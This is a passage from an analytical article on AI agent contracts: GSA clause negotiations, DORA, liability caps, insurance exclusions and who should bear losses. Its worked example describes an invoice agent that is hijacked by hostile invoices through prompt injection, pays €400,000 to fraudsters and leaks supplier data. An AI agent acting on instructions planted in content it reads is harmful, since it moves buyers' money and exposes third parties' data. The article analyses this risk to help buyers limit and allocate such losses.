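Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. A buyer that needs six weeks to repeat its safety checks could not finish in either period. If another company controls the model's retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor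 that used all five business days would have left its customers 54 days, enough for six weeks of checks if the replacement was available immediately.

The March draft mentions neither prompt injection nor staged autonomy, and Will's and Zava's accounts of the final clause describe no duty concerning either. An agency could use its testing right to look for prompt injection, but those accounts mention no maximum attack success rate. The March draft requires a means of human oversight and intervention, but it does not define levels of autonomy or the evidence needed to move between them. Anyone who copies the clause for an AI agent would need to add terms on both prompt injection and staged autonomy.

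A private buyer should also be careful with the 25% figure, which limits what the contractor owes towards decommissioning after termination for cause. On a $60,000 order, the most it would owe is $15,000. The limit does not apply to money the agent pays to criminals. A buyer that copied it as a general liability cap would be worse off than with an ordinary cap of one year's fees.

### Why some buyers obtain more

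GSA could insist on unusual terms because it negotiates for many agencies at once, but its power had limits. In Will's August report, companies warned that they might seek government work outside GSA. After GSA published the final text, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said some terms could still keep technology companies out of the public sector (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

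GSA conceded most on foreign components, political neutrality and responsibility for the supply chain. It also widened the definition of the contractor's own material to include work developed independently of the contract, as the Coalition had asked. It kept its rights to test the system and to be told about weakened safeguards, and it strengthened its right to suspend. This is one negotiation, but it suggests that a private buyer will obtain notice, testing and suspension rights more easily than a promise to take responsibility for another company's model.

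Financial firms in the EU have a different advantage, since DORA makes many contract terms compulsory. A vendor gains nothing by holding out for a bank that will accept less, because competing banks must all ask for the same terms. It can also offer them all one standard addendum, which costs much less than negotiating each contract separately.

These firms have obtained more information from vendors and contracts that are easier to leave, but not necessarily more compensation for losses. DORA lets the parties set the liability cap, so a bank could have the right to inspect everything the vendor does and still recover only one year's fees.

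A manufacturer without such a law to rely on can ask for the addendum the vendor already offers to banks. The vendor has written the document and has staff who know how to comply with it, so it cannot easily call the terms impractical. It may still refuse, because each extra customer with audit rights takes up staff time. The manufacturer should ask before agreeing on a price. Blake warns that buyers have less leverage over data terms once they have settled the price, and the same is probably true of liability.

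### How much of a loss the buyer recovers

Suppose a larger company pays €120,000 a year for its invoice agent, and several hostile invoices cause a loss of €900,000:

- The agent pays €400,000 to fraudsters.
- The company loses €250,000 in profit while it suspends orders to check its suppliers.
- Investigators and lawyers cost €150,000.
- Suppliers whose data leaked settle their claims for €100,000.

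If the vendor's cap equals one year's fees, the company recovers at most €120,000, or 13% of its loss. A cap of five years' fees raises the maximum to €600,000, or 67%. Even with the higher cap, the company bears at least €300,000 if it proves that the vendor caused the entire loss.

Contracts also exclude certain kinds of loss altogether, typically lost profits and any "indirect or consequential" loss. Legal systems define that phrase differently, and the vendor may argue that it includes the stolen payments because a criminal took the money. Under a low cap, an exclusion may not reduce what the buyer can recover, because the remaining losses already exceed the cap. Exclusions matter more once the buyer has negotiated a higher cap.

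| Terms | Most the company can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | €120,000 | 13% |
| Cap of five years' fees | €600,000 | 67% |
| Cap of five years' fees, lost profit excluded | €600,000 | 67% |
| Cap of €1 million for security failures, lost profit excluded | €650,000 | 72% |
| Cap of €1 million for security failures, lost profit and stolen payments excluded | €250,000 | 28% |
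| Any cap, but the vendor has broken no promise and owes no indemnity | €0 | 0% |

A buyer that used its bargaining power to get the €1 million cap could therefore recover less than it would under an ordinary cap of five years' fees. The contract should list the losses that count as direct, including payments to the wrong accounts and the cost of an investigation.

Whether a higher cap for security failures applies also depends on how the contract defines a security failure. If the definition requires unauthorised access to the vendor's systems, the vendor can argue that there was none, because the attacker only sent an email and the agent used access it already had. If the higher cap covers only breaches of data protection duties, it may apply to the leak but not to the stolen €400,000. The definition should expressly include cases where an agent acts on instructions in outside content.

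An indemnity for claims by outsiders would cover the suppliers' €100,000. If the indemnity falls outside the ordinary cap, the most the company can recover under the one-year cap rises to €220,000, or 24%. The indemnity would not usually replace money taken from the company itself, so the buyer needs separate wording for that.

Some contracts cap liability at the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim. If the company pays monthly and the attack happens after three months, the cap is €30,000, about 3% of the loss. A cap based on the fees payable for a full year avoids this. The buyer should also check whether one cap covers the whole contract, because an earlier claim could have used it up.

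Courts can sometimes set aside a liability cap. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires limits on liability in a business's standard terms to be reasonable, though many international contracts are exempt. A small company that could not negotiate has a better argument under this test than a bank whose lawyers rewrote the contract, but testing that argument in court would still be expensive.

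### What insurance covers

A company's ordinary insurance may not cover losses from a deceived AI agent. Crime policies often cover "social engineering", in which a criminal tricks an employee into sending money. The limit for these losses is often much lower than the policy's main limit, and some insurers pay only if the employee checked the request by phone. If no employee saw the request, the insurer could argue that the policy doesn't apply because the criminal didn't trick an employee.

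The company might instead claim under its cover for computer fraud, but two American cases about human employees show that such a claim might not succeed. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this type of cover did not protect the energy company Apache. Criminals had emailed it new bank details in a supplier's name, and staff had paid about $7 million into the account. In 2018 another appeals court reached the opposite result for Medidata, a software company whose staff had wired almost $4.8 million after receiving emails with a forged sender. The policies and facts differed between the two cases. An invoice agent that acts on false bank details closely resembles the Apache case, so a claim for the loss might also fail.

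Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Those policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage, so they would rarely have paid for a false invoice anyway. An exclusion in the vendor's professional liability policy endangers the buyer more, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies of that kind. A small vendor with such an exclusion might owe the buyer €600,000 and be unable to pay.

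Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI performs worse than expected. The insurance linked to the AIUC-1 certificate is another option. Before relying on any of these policies, a buyer should ask whether it treats a successful prompt injection as poor performance, which it might cover, or as a cyberattack, which it might exclude.

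The contract can require the vendor to hold insurance at least equal to its liability cap, and to show the buyer the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate. The buyer should also ask its own insurer to confirm in writing that it will treat an instruction accepted by an AI agent the same as one accepted by an employee. Both requests are easy to make before signing.

### Who should bear the loss

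The best economic argument for placing more of the loss on vendors is that a low cap gives them less reason to improve security. Suppose the €900,000 loss has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year and would be the vendor's fault. The expected loss is €9,000, of which the vendor bears €1,200 under a one-year cap and the buyer bears €7,800.

Now suppose the vendor could halve the risk by spending €2,000 a year on each customer. This would be worthwhile overall, because it would save €4,500. But the vendor would save only €600, so it would have no direct financial reason to act. Under a cap of five years' fees, it would save €3,000 and would gain from the change. Competition and reputation also push vendors to improve security, but buyers can't easily see which agents are safer.

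Full compensation would likewise weaken the buyer's reason to limit what its agent may pay. If the company in the example had kept its largest possible loss to €100,000, the one-year cap of €120,000 would have covered it. A buyer that can't raise the cap may be able to limit its possible loss to less than the cap. This works best for payments. Once a file of suppliers' bank details has leaked, the buyer has little control over the cost, so negotiating a high cap matters more for leaks.

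A very high liability cap may also be worth less than it appears, because one attack that worked on every customer could bankrupt the vendor and leave each customer with a fraction of its claim. Insurers face the same danger when many policyholders use the same model, so they have to limit their exposure to a single event or charge high premiums.

Insurance also does not remove the need to decide who was at fault, because an insurer that has paid the buyer can usually pursue the vendor in the buyer's name, unless the contract waives that right. The vendor's liability cap would normally apply to that claim too, so a buyer that agrees to a low cap reduces what its insurer can recover, and the insurer may charge a higher premium.

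The vendor has the weakest case for a low liability cap when it has broken a specific duty, such as by leaving an agreed control switched off or hiding a failed test, because it could have prevented the breach. The buyer should bear losses that result from permissions it chose after a clear warning. When a new attack succeeds even though both sides did what they promised, the most useful protections are insurance and limits that keep the loss small enough for either party to survive.

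### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Court decisions would help most in establishing what the contracts mean. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a small sum and an accidental error, but it shows why an outsider is likely to claim first against the company that uses the AI. The tribunal did not decide whether such a company could recover the money from its software supplier.

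People outside the contract may also sue the vendor. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. If such claims succeed, vendors will have a stronger reason to negotiate over indemnities, because they will want protection too.

A useful court ruling on prompt injection would decide whether a payment is "unauthorised" when a hijacked agent makes it with valid credentials, and whether the stolen money is a direct loss. Many disputes will probably end in private settlement or arbitration, which leaves no precedent. Vendors and buyers could still publish anonymous summaries of how they divided each loss.

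Insurers' claims data would show how common and how large the losses are. If 300 insured agents went a year without a claim, the rule of three would suggest an annual claim rate below about 1%, assuming that losses were independent. The timing of claims would test that assumption. Ten claims scattered over a year would suggest a risk that insurers can pool, whereas ten in the same week, all involving one model, would support the fear that a single attack could hit everyone.

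Each record would need to include the amount each party finally paid, as well as the agent's version, permissions and safeguards. Vendors would have good grounds for keeping their liability caps low if most losses came from buyers who had ignored clear advice and allowed large automatic payments, but buyers would have a strong case for higher caps if most involved controls that vendors had promised and not maintained. With these records, insurers could charge less for agents with fixed payment limits, and buyers could compare that price with the cost of leaving the limits out.
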